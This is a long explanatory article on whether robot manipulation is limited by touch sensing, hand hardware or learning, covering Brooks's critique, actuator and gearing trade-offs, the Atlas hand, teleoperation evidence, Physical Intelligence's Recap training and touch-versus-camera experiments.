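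In reply to other comments, Brooks made the claim narrower than the essay's title suggests. When one reader proposed replacing touch with infrared, ultrasound, accelerometers and other sensors, Brooks did not object, and said he was criticising the plan to use ordinary colour cameras alone. His argument therefore requires some way to detect contact, but not necessarily a copy of human skin. He did insist that part of the sensing must be in the material that touches the object, because measurements at the motors would miss too much.

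Brooks was less consistent about speed. He told the reader who raised the law clerk's case that humanoid companies are betting on matching all human dexterity at human speed. When someone else asked whether a robot working day and night might be useful at half that speed, he replied that he wasn't arguing about speed, only that current methods won't learn the tasks. The woman with numb fingers did light the match, but slowly, so the videos are much better evidence about speed than about whether a task can be learned.

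Brooks's wider scepticism about humanoids still attracts attention. In February, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted the essay in *Fortune* against Elon Musk's vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants. Fernholz's profile, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, presents Brooks as arguing that the humanoid craze is doomed. That forecast also depends on legs, safety and cost, so if humanoids failed commercially, that alone wouldn't show that Brooks was right about touch.

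### A plan that touch adjusts

Brooks also thinks that robots are learning the wrong kind of rule. He describes a policy as responding only to current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. He suggests that the plan might resemble a finite state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving from one to the next.

Research on lifting fits this description well. The reach ends when the fingers touch the object, and the next stage ends when the object leaves the table. The brain predicts what the fingers should feel at each of these points, and when. If someone lifts an 800-gram object and then a 200-gram one they expect to weigh the same, the lighter object leaves the table earlier than predicted, and the Pacinian fibres signal the mismatch. The person cuts the lift short, but the correction takes about a tenth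 of a second, so the hand still rises too high.

If the object is heavier than expected, the person doesn't feel it leave the table at the predicted moment and slowly increases the force until it lifts. The missing signal triggers this increase. A rule that used only the current touch reading couldn't respond this way, because it would have no record of what should have happened by then.

People may depend on prediction partly because their nerves are slow. With a delay of about 100 milliseconds, they can't steer every small movement by feel. A robot with faster reactions might need less prediction, so the human approach isn't necessarily the best one to copy.

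Brooks's description of robot policies is also a little too simple. An action chunk is a short plan, though touch usually can't adjust it. The card-dealing robot of Ji and colleagues comes closer to what Brooks wants, because its fast network uses touch to correct the plan. It has no explicit stages, but a policy can represent stages implicitly if its input includes a record of what has happened so far.

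It is harder to know whether a network would learn to use that record. If every object in the demonstrations weighs what it appears to weigh, they don't train the network to handle one that is heavier or lighter than it looks.

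## The view that hands, motors and batteries are the limit

Some roboticists think robots fall furthest short in physically acting on what they sense. A robot that feels a glass slipping has to tighten its grip in time, with a hand that fits around the glass and keeps working after thousands of glasses. Shaoshan Liu, in BLOG@CACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI*, calls dexterous hands "the linchpin" and argues that without them robots can see and move around but can't fully act. On this view, better learning can't make up for a poor body, because a policy can only choose among movements the hand can make.

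### Motors in the fingers or in the forearm

The most common grippers have one degree of freedom, while a human hand has 21 or 22, depending on how one counts. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, an online survey of recent designs, lists five things a designer wants from a robot hand: strength, small size, precision, durability and a low price. These goals conflict because each independently moving joint needs its own motor, and motors take up space.

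Some makers put a small motor in each joint. This keeps the mechanism between motor and joint short, but a motor that fits inside a finger is weak. Halving a motor's length and diameter cuts its volume to an eighth, and its torque, or turning force, falls by at least as much. Motors in the fingers also add weight at the far end of the arm, so the elbow and shoulder need stronger motors.

Others put the motors in the forearm, where there is room for bigger ones, and connect them to the joints with cords called tendons, so the fingers can be slim and light. Most of the human hand's grip strength also comes from muscles in the forearm. *CRAFT* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand of this type with soft plastic joints between the hard sections of each finger, so a finger gives way when it touches something. But a tendon can only pull, so each joint needs a spring or another tendon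 to move it back. Tendons also stretch, wear and rub against their guides, which makes it harder to know exactly where a fingertip is.

A designer can also save money and space by using fewer motors. RUKA, a hand from New York University, has 15 degrees of freedom, but its motors control only six of them independently. The other joints move along with these, and the fingers wrap around whatever they touch. This gives a firm hold on many shapes, but the robot can't choose the position of each joint. Human hands are slightly limited in the same way, since most people can't bend the last joint of a finger on its own.

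Makers of humanoid robots have not settled on where to put the hand motors. Tesla recently moved those of its Optimus humanoid into the forearm, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. Boston Dynamics puts them in the finger joints of its humanoid, Atlas.

### How gearing hides contact

Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, and robot fingers need low speed and high torque. Gears reduce the speed and increase the torque. With a gear ratio of 100, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets up to 100 times the motor's torque.

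The same exchange makes sensing harder. A robot can estimate a contact force from the current its motor draws, but the gears reduce the force before it reaches the motor. Suppose an object presses on a finger 5 centimetres from the joint with a force of 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. The torque at the joint is 0.05 newton-metres. With a gear ratio of 10, the motor has to resist 0.005 newton-metres, and with a ratio of 200, only 0.00025. If friction at the motor is 0.001 newton-metres (a figure made up for illustration), the robot can easily detect the contact with the low ratio, but friction masks it with the high one.

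High gearing also makes a finger less backdrivable, meaning that it is harder to move by pushing on it from outside. The motor's effective inertia at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, so it is 400 times as great at a ratio of 200 as at a ratio of 10. When a highly geared finger hits a table, the motor can't change speed quickly enough to let the finger give way, so the gear teeth absorb the impact.

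Low gearing has worked very well in legs. The builders of MIT's Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot, pioneered driving each joint with a fairly large motor through a low gear ratio. The motors register the force of each footstep, and the gears survive hard landings. But a finger has no room for a large motor, and a small one with low gearing would overheat, because a motor's heat rises with the square of its current. With a gear ratio of 10 instead of 200, the same motor would need 20 times the current to hold the same load and would produce 400 times the heat. Low gearing therefore makes a finger more sensitive and harder to break, but gives it a much weaker grip unless the motor is bigger.

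The hand makers Wuji and Sharpa use higher gear ratios and rely on software to make the fingers yield. This works for gentle contact, but the software can react only after a sensor has registered the contact, so the gears still take the start of a sudden blow. Touch sensors on the fingertips avoid part of the problem because they measure the contact before the gears weaken the signal. For heavily geared hands, Brooks was right that measurements at the motors miss too much.

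Liu says that no actuator technology yet combines excellent precision, power for its size and compliance (the ability to yield on contact). Healthy adults pinch with an average force of about 69 newtons between two fingertips, while the advertised force of research hands is a few dozen newtons per fingertip. Liu considers the research hands' force enough for many assembly tasks but short of what people can do, especially if the hand also has to be compact and durable.

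### The four-fingered Atlas hand

Boston Dynamics unveiled a new hand for Atlas on October 1, 2026. Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behaviour, told *IEEE Spectrum* that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off" and that many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture (quoted in Dave Lee, *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, 2026).

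The Atlas hand has a thumb with four degrees of freedom and three fingers with three each, for a total of 13, up from seven in the previous version. Kim Dong-ho (2026), in the Korean report *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화*, describes how the company decided against a little finger. Engineers compared designs in simulation and as 3D-printed models, and spent a day with their own little fingers strapped so that they couldn't use them separately. They concluded that the extra control from another finger wouldn't justify the added complexity, power use, parts and maintenance.

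The strapping experiment was informal. It showed that people can manage with four fingers, but people have an excellent sense of touch and a lifetime of practice, so a clumsier robot might need the fifth finger more.

The effect on maintenance is easier to work out. Suppose each actuator has a 99% chance of lasting a year and failures are independent. A hand with 13 actuators then has an 88% chance of needing no repairs that year. Adding a little finger like the other fingers would bring the number of actuators to 16 and lower the chance to 85%. With 22 actuators, about one for each degree of freedom in a human hand, the chance would be 80%. For a robot with two hands, the chance that neither needs a repair would be 77% with 13 actuators per hand and 64% with 22.

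Boston Dynamics also tried to make each joint last longer. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in the Russian article *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида* that the 13 actuators are identical and that no cables run through the joints, where bending would wear them out. Earlier versions of the hand were stronger than necessary, so the engineers slightly reduced the grip force to make it simpler to control.

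The company's main test figure is that the hand withstands a load of more than 45 kilograms, close to the 50 kilograms that Boston Dynamics gives as the whole robot's maximum lift. But a hand can carry a heavy load on hooked fingers without being able to squeeze nearly as hard, and a load limit doesn't show how long the hand will last.

In the company's video, Atlas fits a bit into a power drill, presses its button and drills a hole in a piece of wood. It also tightens a small nut with its fingertips, spins a drumstick and moves two golf balls around at once. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, says that the hand can also run grinders, nail guns and welding torches, and that its joints are backdrivable. The robot can use ordinary tools because its hand is about the size of a person's. Since a company chooses which attempts to show, the video is good evidence that the hand can make these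 movements but weak evidence that it makes them reliably.

Some competitors offer far more degrees of freedom. Boston Dynamics stopped at 13, which suggests that it considers durability harder to achieve than extra joints. Boston Dynamics' earlier interview *Ask a roboticist meet Karl* gave a similar reason for not copying the human hand. Atlas picks up heavy objects, and its hands have to stay intact if it hits a table or falls over.

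### Jointed fingers in factories

Durability was central to Brooks's 2025 essay. He wrote that no one had built jointed fingers with enough robustness, force and lifetime for real industrial use. Researchers had built many hands modelled on the human hand over several decades, but none had led to a design that worked outside the laboratory.

Boston Dynamics now challenges this claim most directly. It says that the new hand is strong enough for the repeated knocks of industrial work, and it has opened a centre at a Hyundai plant in Georgia where Atlas practises in a replica of a real production environment. But this practice is still only preparation for industrial use. According to Lee's extract from the *IEEE Spectrum* article, human-sized hands in general are good only for research and demonstrations for now, and probably for the immediate future.

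Artificial hands for amputees are better evidence against Brooks, because people wear them in daily life. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* describes the hands from Psyonic and BrainCo as durable, though still less reliable than human ones. Psyonic's hand and BrainCo's Revo 2 each have only six motor-controlled degrees of freedom, so they show that simple jointed fingers can be fairly tough, but they provide less evidence about hands with 13 or 22.

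Factory work also wears out a hand quickly. A robot that grasps something every five seconds for two eight-hour shifts closes its hand about 11,500 times a day, or about a million times in three months. In a review of soft robotic hands, Ma (2025) mentions air-driven textile bellows rated for millions of movements. At that pace, bellows rated for four million movements would last about a year. That rating would cover only one component, and a hand stops working when any essential part fails.

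A short lifetime might be acceptable if hands were cheap and quick to replace. A $50,000 hand that lasts 2,000 hours costs $25 per hour of work, while a $3,000 hand that lasts 500 hours costs $6. These prices are realistic, but the lifetimes are invented. Boston Dynamics builds the main parts of its hand as modules to make repairs easier. Brooks's demand for a long lifetime is therefore partly a demand for low cost and few stoppages, which cheaper hands and easier repairs could also help meet. Brooks would be clearly wrong if many-fingered hands had worked for thousands of hours at a customer's plant, at a cost the customer was willing to pay. As of late 2026, public evidence does not show that they have.

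### Whether hands can improve as chips did

Some people expect robots to improve slowly because machinery doesn't improve exponentially the way computer chips have. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by making them smaller, which also made them cheaper and faster. A robot hand can't keep shrinking because it has to hold objects like cups and drills, which stay the same size. Its fingers also have to exert the same forces, and the strength of metals and the magnetic limits of iron restrict how small a strong motor can be.

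The argument is sound for strength. A finger of Robonaut 2, a humanoid that NASA sent to the International Space Station in 2011, can push with about 22 newtons. Liu reports a few dozen newtons for current research hands, which is a modest improvement. Torque per kilogram is harder to track, because some makers quote the peak a motor can reach for a second or two, while others quote what it can sustain without overheating. Some also include the gearbox in the weight and others don't.

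Degrees of freedom haven't grown much either. The encyclopedia article *Humanoid hand* lists 20 for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, first released in 2005, and says research hands of that era often cost more than $100,000 each. The other figures below come from *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Price of one hand |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow Dexterous Hand (2005) | 20 | Often over $100,000 for its class |
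| Sharpa Wave | 22 | Often over $50,000 |
| LEAP v2 Advanced | 22 | $3,000 |
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | About $1,500 |
| RUKA | 15, of which motors control 6 | Under $1,300 |
| CRAFT | 20, of which motors control 15 | About $600 |

Hand prices have fallen, but the rate depends on which hands are compared. Between the Shadow and the Sharpa Wave, the price halved once in about 21 years. Between the Shadow and the LEAP hand, it halved five times, or about once every four years. The second comparison overstates the decline, because LEAP is an open-source design that laboratories can build themselves, while a commercial price also covers labour, support and profit. Both rates are far slower than that of chips. If the price had halved every two years, a $100,000 hand would now cost about $70.

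Mechanical products can still get cheaper quickly for a while, because makers find savings as they produce more of the same part. Each Atlas needs 26 identical finger actuators, so a thousand robots would need 26,000. The price can't fall below the cost of materials and assembly, but few robot hands are close to that limit. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* predicts good, dexterous hands for a few thousand dollars within five years. Based on the table, this prediction is quite plausible for price and number of joints, but less certain for durability.

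Engineers can make robots more durable without any advance in physics by removing the parts that break. Boston Dynamics did this with Stretch, a wheeled robot that unloads boxes from lorry trailers. The second generation has 81% less internal cabling, a reduction of about 800 metres, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026). Such gains are large but hard to repeat, because each round leaves fewer parts to remove.

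Robot hands may already be precise enough. 1X's humanoid NEO positions its fingers to within about 0.2 millimetres, John Koetsier says in *Neo's amazing new hands*. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's guess, based on videos, that robots trained from demonstrations work with a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres, which is at least 50 times as coarse. The arm adds errors of its own, but most of a gap that large probably comes from sensing and control rather than from the fingers.

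### Batteries

Batteries have improved slowly too. Lithium-ion cells now store roughly three to four times as much energy per kilogram as the first commercial ones did in 1991, or about one doubling every two decades. The number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, would have grown by a factor of more than 100,000 over the same period.

Slow progress in batteries matters less when a robot can recharge or change them. Stretch runs for two shifts on one charge, and a fast charger brings it back to 90% in about 75 minutes. It has an easier job than a humanoid because it rolls on a heavy base and doesn't have to carry its battery on two legs. Atlas goes to a charging station when its power runs low, swaps its own batteries and returns to work. If a battery lasted two hours and took two hours to charge, one spare could keep such a robot going almost continuously.

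Run time is a more serious limit far from a charging station, for example on a building site without power or in a collapsed building. But it can't explain why robots in general lack human abilities, because laboratory arms that run on mains electricity still struggle with tasks such as inserting a plug.

### What a simple gripper can do

Two-finger grippers already do much useful work. The common type, which has two parallel jaws, dates from the mid-1960s. Brooks reports that the German company Schunk now sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are common for boxes and parcels, and shippers have adapted their packaging to suit them because suction picks up soft packages faster than any other method.

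Stretch, which also lifts boxes by suction, shows that a robot doesn't need a human-like hand to be worth buying. It can unload up to 1,000 boxes an hour, depending on their weight and how neatly they are stacked. Le Fil Robotique reports that Stretch robots have together worked more than 100,000 hours and moved tens of millions of boxes, which suggests an average of a few hundred an hour.

Schunk's catalogue can also support the opposite argument. A factory can choose a gripper for one part because the robot will handle that part all day. A robot as general as a person would have to handle a screw, a pillow and a frying pan in the same hour, and it couldn't carry a special gripper for each.

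Some movements are mechanically impossible for an ordinary two-finger gripper acting alone. It can hold a pen but can't roll it between its fingers, because its jaws only move together and apart. It can hold a power drill but has no finger left to pull the trigger. It also struggles to keep a long, thin object from twisting, since it holds the object at only two places. A robot can often get round these limits by putting the object down and picking it up at another angle, pushing it against a table or using a second arm. Two grippers could operate the drill together, but then neither would be free to steady the wood being drilled.

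Hands seem to be what limits robots in this kind of work. A pair of Sharpa hands can cost more than the rest of the robot, factories try to avoid needing fingers, and some of the most productive robots move boxes. Better hands would probably help most with tools and with small objects that a robot has to turn as it works.

A laboratory can already have a hand with 15 motor-controlled degrees of freedom for about $600, but it still has to work out how to control them. Even the company behind the new Atlas hand does not treat hardware as the main limit. In *Boston Dynamics: 1 on 1 with Atlas director of robot behavior*, Koetsier introduces an interview with Rodriguez by saying that AI is now the main bottleneck for humanoid robots.

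## The view that present hardware is enough and learning is the limit

Physical Intelligence, whose robot learned to plug in a charger without a touch sensor, has built its business on the idea that AI is the bottleneck. Co-founder Karol Hausman says in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that robots have always been "bottlenecked on intelligence". Hausman points out that robots could already clean a whole house more than a decade ago if a person controlled them remotely. Hausman accepts that robot hands have improved a lot since then and may eventually let robots do more. But even a robot with simple grippers still performs worse on its own than with a human operator, so a better hand would not solve the main problem.

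### The teleoperation argument

In this argument, a controller is any rule that determines the robot's next command from its sensor readings so far. A learned policy and a person operating the robot are both controllers.

1. A person who sees only what the robot's cameras show, and acts only through its arms and grippers, completes a task to some standard, such as nine times out of ten within five minutes.
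2. At least one controller can therefore complete the task to that standard with this hardware.
3. So the robot's cameras, arms and grippers are good enough for that task at that standard.
4. If the robot's own policy does worse, it lacks a better controller.

Suppose the person succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts and the policy in 40. A better controller could then add at least 50 successes, and the hardware accounts for at most 10 of the policy's 60 failures.

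The argument doesn't cover the robot's computer, because the operator's brain did the computing. A chip that fits on the robot might be too slow to do the same job in time, so a better controller could still require better computing hardware, though not better hands or sensors.

### From the PR1 to the present

The usual example is the PR1, a two-armed robot on wheels that Kenneth Salisbury's group built at Stanford in the late 2000s. According to Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics*, the prototype cost $50,000 and each arm could hold about 12 pounds (5.4 kilograms). Springs carried the weight of the arms, so the motors could be weak enough to be safe around people. The designers based the robot's strength on everyday objects such as frying pans and milk jugs.

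In videos listed in Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka "Rosie")*, a person remotely controls the PR1 robot as it unloads a dishwasher, cleans up a room, brings a beer and feeds someone. In the MIT course notes *Robotic Manipulation*, Tedrake (2020) calls the teleoperation footage a classic example of useful work with a very simple hand.

The company Willow Garage later let people operate the PR1's successor, the PR2, in its Heaphy Project. IEEE Spectrum quotes a European roboticist who concluded after seeing a demonstration that the key problem in getting a robot to do laundry and dishes "is really software". In a talk abstract, Robohub's *Sidd Srinivasa* (2017), the roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa similarly contrasts robots that fail in moderate clutter with people who do remarkable things when they operate the same hardware. Handa showed the PR1 alongside surgical and space robots in the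 guest lecture *The role of teleoperation (with VR/AR) in robotics* and concluded that "we are not lacking in hardware".

More recently, the low-cost Mobile ALOHA robot became famous for sautéing shrimp. Stanford Engineering's *Meet the robot that learned to sauté shrimp* notes that some of the tasks the robot performed on video weren't autonomous. Those tasks are the useful ones for Hausman's argument because they show what the hardware can do when a person controls it.

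### What a teleoperated success shows

A video of a robot unloading a dishwasher may show only the best of many takes, as Hausman acknowledges of robot videos in general. An operator who handles each item correctly 99% of the time has only a 74% chance of emptying a dishwasher of 30 items without a mistake.

Steve Cousins, who ran Willow Garage, told IEEE Spectrum that people took much longer to do tasks by operating the robot than with their own bodies. An operator who takes four times as long has shown only that the hardware is good enough for work at a quarter of human speed.

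The operator must also be limited to the robot's own senses, and often isn't. Handa helped develop DexPilot, a system in which a robot hand copies the movements of a person's bare hand. Its operators used the robot to pull paper money out of a wallet without any touch feedback, which is strong evidence of what the robot's fingers can do. But they stood close to the robot and watched it directly, so their success is little evidence of whether a robot's cameras would have been enough.

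An operator's failure is harder to interpret. Rudin (2026) argues in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* that operators move slowly and overcorrect because they can't feel what they are touching or judge depth reliably. If the robot has touch sensors but the operator doesn't receive their readings, a policy that uses them might succeed where the person failed.

It is unclear how much this handicap matters. Handa says that HaptX, which makes teleoperation systems with touch feedback, found that its users needed the feedback only for the first few trials. This evidence is anecdotal, but notable because it goes against the company's commercial interest. However, people who moved pegs with numbed fingers showed no consistent improvement over 320 movements.

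Teleoperation also affects which tasks researchers study. Operators can't record demonstrations of tasks they can't do, so those tasks rarely appear in training data or published success rates. *RAPID Hand Prototype* (2025) says that many affordable robot hands have too few degrees of freedom, or fingers that are too bulky, to use complex tools or play the piano like a human. The roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, warns that laundry folding is in a "sweet spot" for current techniques, so success at it is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Physical Intelligence judged two tasks in Holson's challenge physically impossible for its gripper, which is too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

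Better hardware may still help a policy even where existing hardware is good enough for a person. The people who demonstrated plug insertion to the Toyota robot succeeded in 87% of their attempts, while the best policy succeeded in only half. That gap fits Hausman's view. But touch pads also helped the policy a great deal, without extra demonstrations. A policy trained on only 202 examples may need more help from its sensors than a skilled person, who can often manage with a poor view of the socket.

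### Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data

Moravec thought that machines needed far more computing power to see and move as people do. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) accepts the evolutionary part of his explanation but treats the paradox as a problem of "data sparsity". People have little conscious knowledge of how they hold a pencil or wipe a pan, so they can't write it down as a program. They also don't describe it on the internet, because everyone already knows how to do it. A language model can therefore learn a lot of mathematics from text but very little about how to wipe a pan.

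This view explains why machines have stayed clumsy despite powerful chips, and it suggests that better learning is the remedy. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, says that unprecedented commercial investment in robotics now rests on the single idea that large-scale data will do for physical intelligence what it did for language.

Sergey Levine, another founder of Physical Intelligence, describes an early test of the idea in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026). Before starting the company, Levine and colleagues asked 33 other laboratories for their robot data, trained one model on all of it and sent the model back to a few of them. The model ran on those laboratories' own robots, in tasks such as routing cables, and its success rate was on average 50% higher than that of the systems the laboratories had developed. The hardware was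 the same, so learning had been holding these robots back. But both the model and the data differed, so it's unclear from this test how much of the improvement came from data alone.

Robot data is still scarce. Rudin, who runs Flexion, a company that trains robots in simulation, says teleoperation datasets are over 100,000 times smaller than those used to train language and vision models. Rudin agrees that learning is the limit, but doesn't think hiring more operators can close the gap, because every new door handle or type of package would require new demonstrations.

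Levine replies that collecting real-world data is no harder than building a bridge, and that robots will gather it themselves once they are useful enough to sell. A million robots working eight hours a day would record eight million hours daily, roughly a hundred times as much as Physical Intelligence's whole collection of demonstrations. But nobody will buy a million robots until they work fairly well, so the data needed to get them to that point must come from elsewhere.

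Rudin would fill the gap with simulation, where robots can practise millions of times without breaking anything. Hausman says this works well for walking, because the robot mainly needs an accurate model of its own body. Handling things also requires a model of every object the robot might touch. When Physical Intelligence's robot was folding chocolate boxes, a new shipment of cardboard arrived with poor perforations, so the sheets stuck together and the robot ended up with two on the table. A simplified simulation would probably have left out this problem.

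More data of the same kind isn't enough either. Hausman reports that on three tasks, including box folding, performance levelled off as the company collected more demonstrations in the usual way.

### How π∗0.6 learns from experience

Physical Intelligence then had its robots practise. Its announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), explains why a robot that only imitates is unreliable. Any policy makes small mistakes, such as placing a gripper slightly off target. These put the robot in situations its demonstrations didn't cover, where it is likely to make bigger mistakes. If a policy errs on a small fraction ε of its steps, and one error can spoil every step after it, the number of bad steps in an attempt of T steps can grow in proportion to εT². An attempt ten times as long could then contain a hundred times as many bad steps.

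Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called Recap that trains the robot on its own attempts. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of what it does. After an initial round of training on demonstrations, the robot goes through a cycle:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
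2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. Failure counts as a very large number of steps.
3. The software compares predictions before and after each movement to calculate its "advantage", the number of steps it saved or cost.
4. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a label on each movement that says whether its advantage was positive or negative. When the robot goes back to work, the software asks it for positive movements.

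Suppose the robot is about to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine, and the value function predicts 100 more steps. Ten steps later, it should predict 90. If it predicts 80, the robot has saved 10 steps, and the advantage is +10. If the robot has gripped the handle at a bad angle, the prediction might rise to 120, which gives an advantage of −30. The bad grip gets this negative score even though the robot won't get stuck until it tries to insert the portafilter. Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at the company, says the value function could detect a bad angle 30 or 40 steps before the insertion failed.

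The real method is slightly more lenient than this example, because each task has its own threshold for what counts as positive. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that the expert did the right thing.

A policy that only imitates can do no better than its demonstrations. Recap could do better by combining the best parts of different attempts, such as a quick grasp from one and a neat fold from another. The policy's movements also vary slightly at random, so it sometimes tries something no demonstrator did, and training on the labels makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

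In theory, favouring high-advantage movements guarantees improvement over the behaviour that produced the data if the advantages are accurate. That behaviour is a mixture of human demonstrations and earlier policies, so the robot isn't guaranteed to beat the best operator. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores little, which makes it unlikely to discover a completely new technique. *ExToken* (2026) proposes a more structured way for such models to explore.

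The robot in these experiments had two arms with six joints each, two-finger grippers and three cameras. It sensed its joint and gripper positions but had no touch sensors. Some of the practice was quite short:

| Task | Practice, in two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 attempts without corrections | 50% more items per hour, with over 90% success |
| Assembling boxes | 1,200 attempts alone and 720 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour, with about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
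| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 1,200 attempts without corrections | 97% success at a task the robot had often failed |

Rudin warns that millions of real-world practice attempts would take years and destroy the hardware. These robots needed at most a couple of thousand attempts per task, because they started from a policy that already worked fairly well.

On espresso making and on laundry with many types of garment, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The team also tried two other reinforcement learning methods on the T-shirt and shorts task, using the same practice data. Neither did much better than the policy from before practice, so the choice of learning method made a large difference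 even with the same hardware and data.

This is some of the best evidence for Hausman's view, because the robot became much more productive without new parts, using grippers about as simple as the PR1's. But nobody tested whether touch sensors or better hands would have improved it further. The main experiments also did not compare the robot with its human operators, so the company's suggestion that practice may eventually make robots superhuman remains unproven. People still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

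### Data recorded without touch

Brooks's objection applies to practice as well as to demonstrations, because neither can supply a signal that no sensor records. Suppose a robot has to pick up lidded paper cups, half of them full and half empty. A firm grip crushes the empty ones, and a gentle grip drops the full ones. If the robot can't sense any difference between them, it will succeed about half the time, however many cups it has trained on.

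That limit applies only if the robot has no other clue. It could squeeze the cup gently and check its gripper position to see whether the cup gives way, or lift the cup slightly and watch for slipping. With practice, it might learn to make these checks, or to support every cup from below so that it doesn't need to know which are full.

Physical Intelligence's robot did learn to control how hard it pressed in one task without touch sensors. Before brewing espresso, it has to tamp the ground coffee, or press it flat. The people demonstrating the task had focused on getting the coffee flat, and the robot learned to press so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. Springenberg says that 30 to 50 attempts with human corrections made it much gentler. But about the same pressure suits every portion of coffee, so the robot could learn one movement and repeat it. The cups are harder because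 the right force varies from cup to cup.

Teleoperation can test the objection for a given task. If an operator can handle the cups reliably using only the robot's camera images, the images must contain enough information, and a policy could in principle learn to use it. If operators keep crushing cups until they get touch feedback, the shortage of data is partly due to missing sensors, and more recordings without touch probably won't help much.

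### Dropped plates and judgement

Levine said in May 2026 that judgement was replacing movement as the hardest problem. When Physical Intelligence started two years earlier, its biggest challenge was getting basic motor skills to work with any reliability. Its robots now have good basic skills for many tasks but often fail to choose the right action when something unexpected happens. In a recent kitchen test, a robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again.

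Levine gives a similar example of a robot that may make a peanut butter sandwich well nine times out of ten, but drops it the tenth time and then has to clean the floor. Almost anything can go wrong in a home, so Levine considers dealing with such problems basically equivalent to the whole of AI.

Levine also sees an advantage in the shift, because these problems resemble those that language models already face. A person can correct the robot's reasoning by writing down what it should have thought, without operating the arms. Better memory should help too, since a plate that has been on the floor may still look clean. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced models with short-term and long-term memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes.

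Levine is describing tasks that the company's robots can already mostly do, so judgement is the next obstacle. Better judgement wouldn't help a gripper that can't fit inside a sleeve. The plate also needed a second wash only because the robot had dropped it. If a robot puts away every plate it drops without rewashing it, a grip that halves the drops would leave half as many dirty plates in the rack, as would enough judgement to rewash half of the dropped plates.

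## Whether cameras can replace touch: controlled comparisons

A robot can do without touch sensors if its cameras supply the same information. To test whether they do, researchers train two policies on the same demonstrations, give only one the touch readings, and count how often each succeeds. Such comparisons became common in 2026 and vary a lot in size and quality.

### Reading force from a bending finger

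A camera can measure force if something in its view bends under that force. Many grippers have Fin Ray fingers, soft ribbed wedges that curve around whatever they press on. A wrist camera sees these fingers up close, and they bend more when the gripper squeezes harder.

*Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) describes a network that estimates force from the bend of the gripper's fingers. To train it, the researchers pressed the gripper against fixtures connected to a force sensor, gently and firmly and at many contact points, and recorded a camera image with each measured force. Software isolates the fingers in each image so that the network uses only their shape and the object's appearance can't affect the estimate. After training, the robot no longer needs the force sensor.

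*A Model-based Visual Contact Localization and Force Sensing System* (2026) instead uses a physics simulation of the soft finger. The software searches for the force that would bend the simulated finger into the shape in the camera image. Its estimates were typically off by 0.23 newtons while the grip tightened and by 0.48 newtons over the whole grasp, roughly the weight of 23 and 49 grams. That is accurate enough for holding a plug, though Figure's fingertip sensors can detect a force as small as the weight of three grams.

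The method works best with soft fingers. Suppose a finger bends by 1 millimetre per newton and the camera can detect a bend of 0.2 millimetres (both numbers are invented). The smallest force it can detect is then 0.2 newtons. With a finger ten times as stiff, the smallest detectable force is 2 newtons, about the weight of 200 grams. But a softer finger holds objects in place less precisely.

Cameras can't detect some of what happens when a robot touches an object. When a stiff finger holds a hard object, the force can double without visibly changing the shape of either. An object that is about to slip looks the same as one the robot holds securely. A camera that takes 30 images a second can follow vibrations only up to about 15 a second, so it misses most of the vibrations that people use to notice small slips. It also can't see fingers inside a bag.

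### Touch and wrist cameras in 1,000 rollouts

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues at Toyota published one of the largest comparisons so far. They tested six types of task, including plug insertion, in 1,000 rollouts. As in the plug test, the policies for each task differed only in their sensors and faced the same starting positions. On three tasks, the team also switched off the wrist camera and left the other two cameras on. Each percentage below comes from 25 to 60 rollouts.

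| Task | Wrist camera | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block in a tight space | On | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Placing a rigid block | On | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Placing a sponge without squashing it | On | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Putting a straw through a cup lid | On | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | Off | 21.7% | 81.7% |
| | On | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug | Off | 15.0% | 46.7% |
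| | On | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | Off | 21.7% | 71.7% |
| | On | 46.7% | 65.0% |

Touch made no difference to placing a rigid block, a task mostly visible to the cameras. The gains for the sponge and the tight space were small enough to be due to chance. Touch added 22 points on the straw task, which is more surprising because the hole in the lid was in plain view. Most of that gain came from two of the five starting positions, where the policy without touch rarely succeeded.

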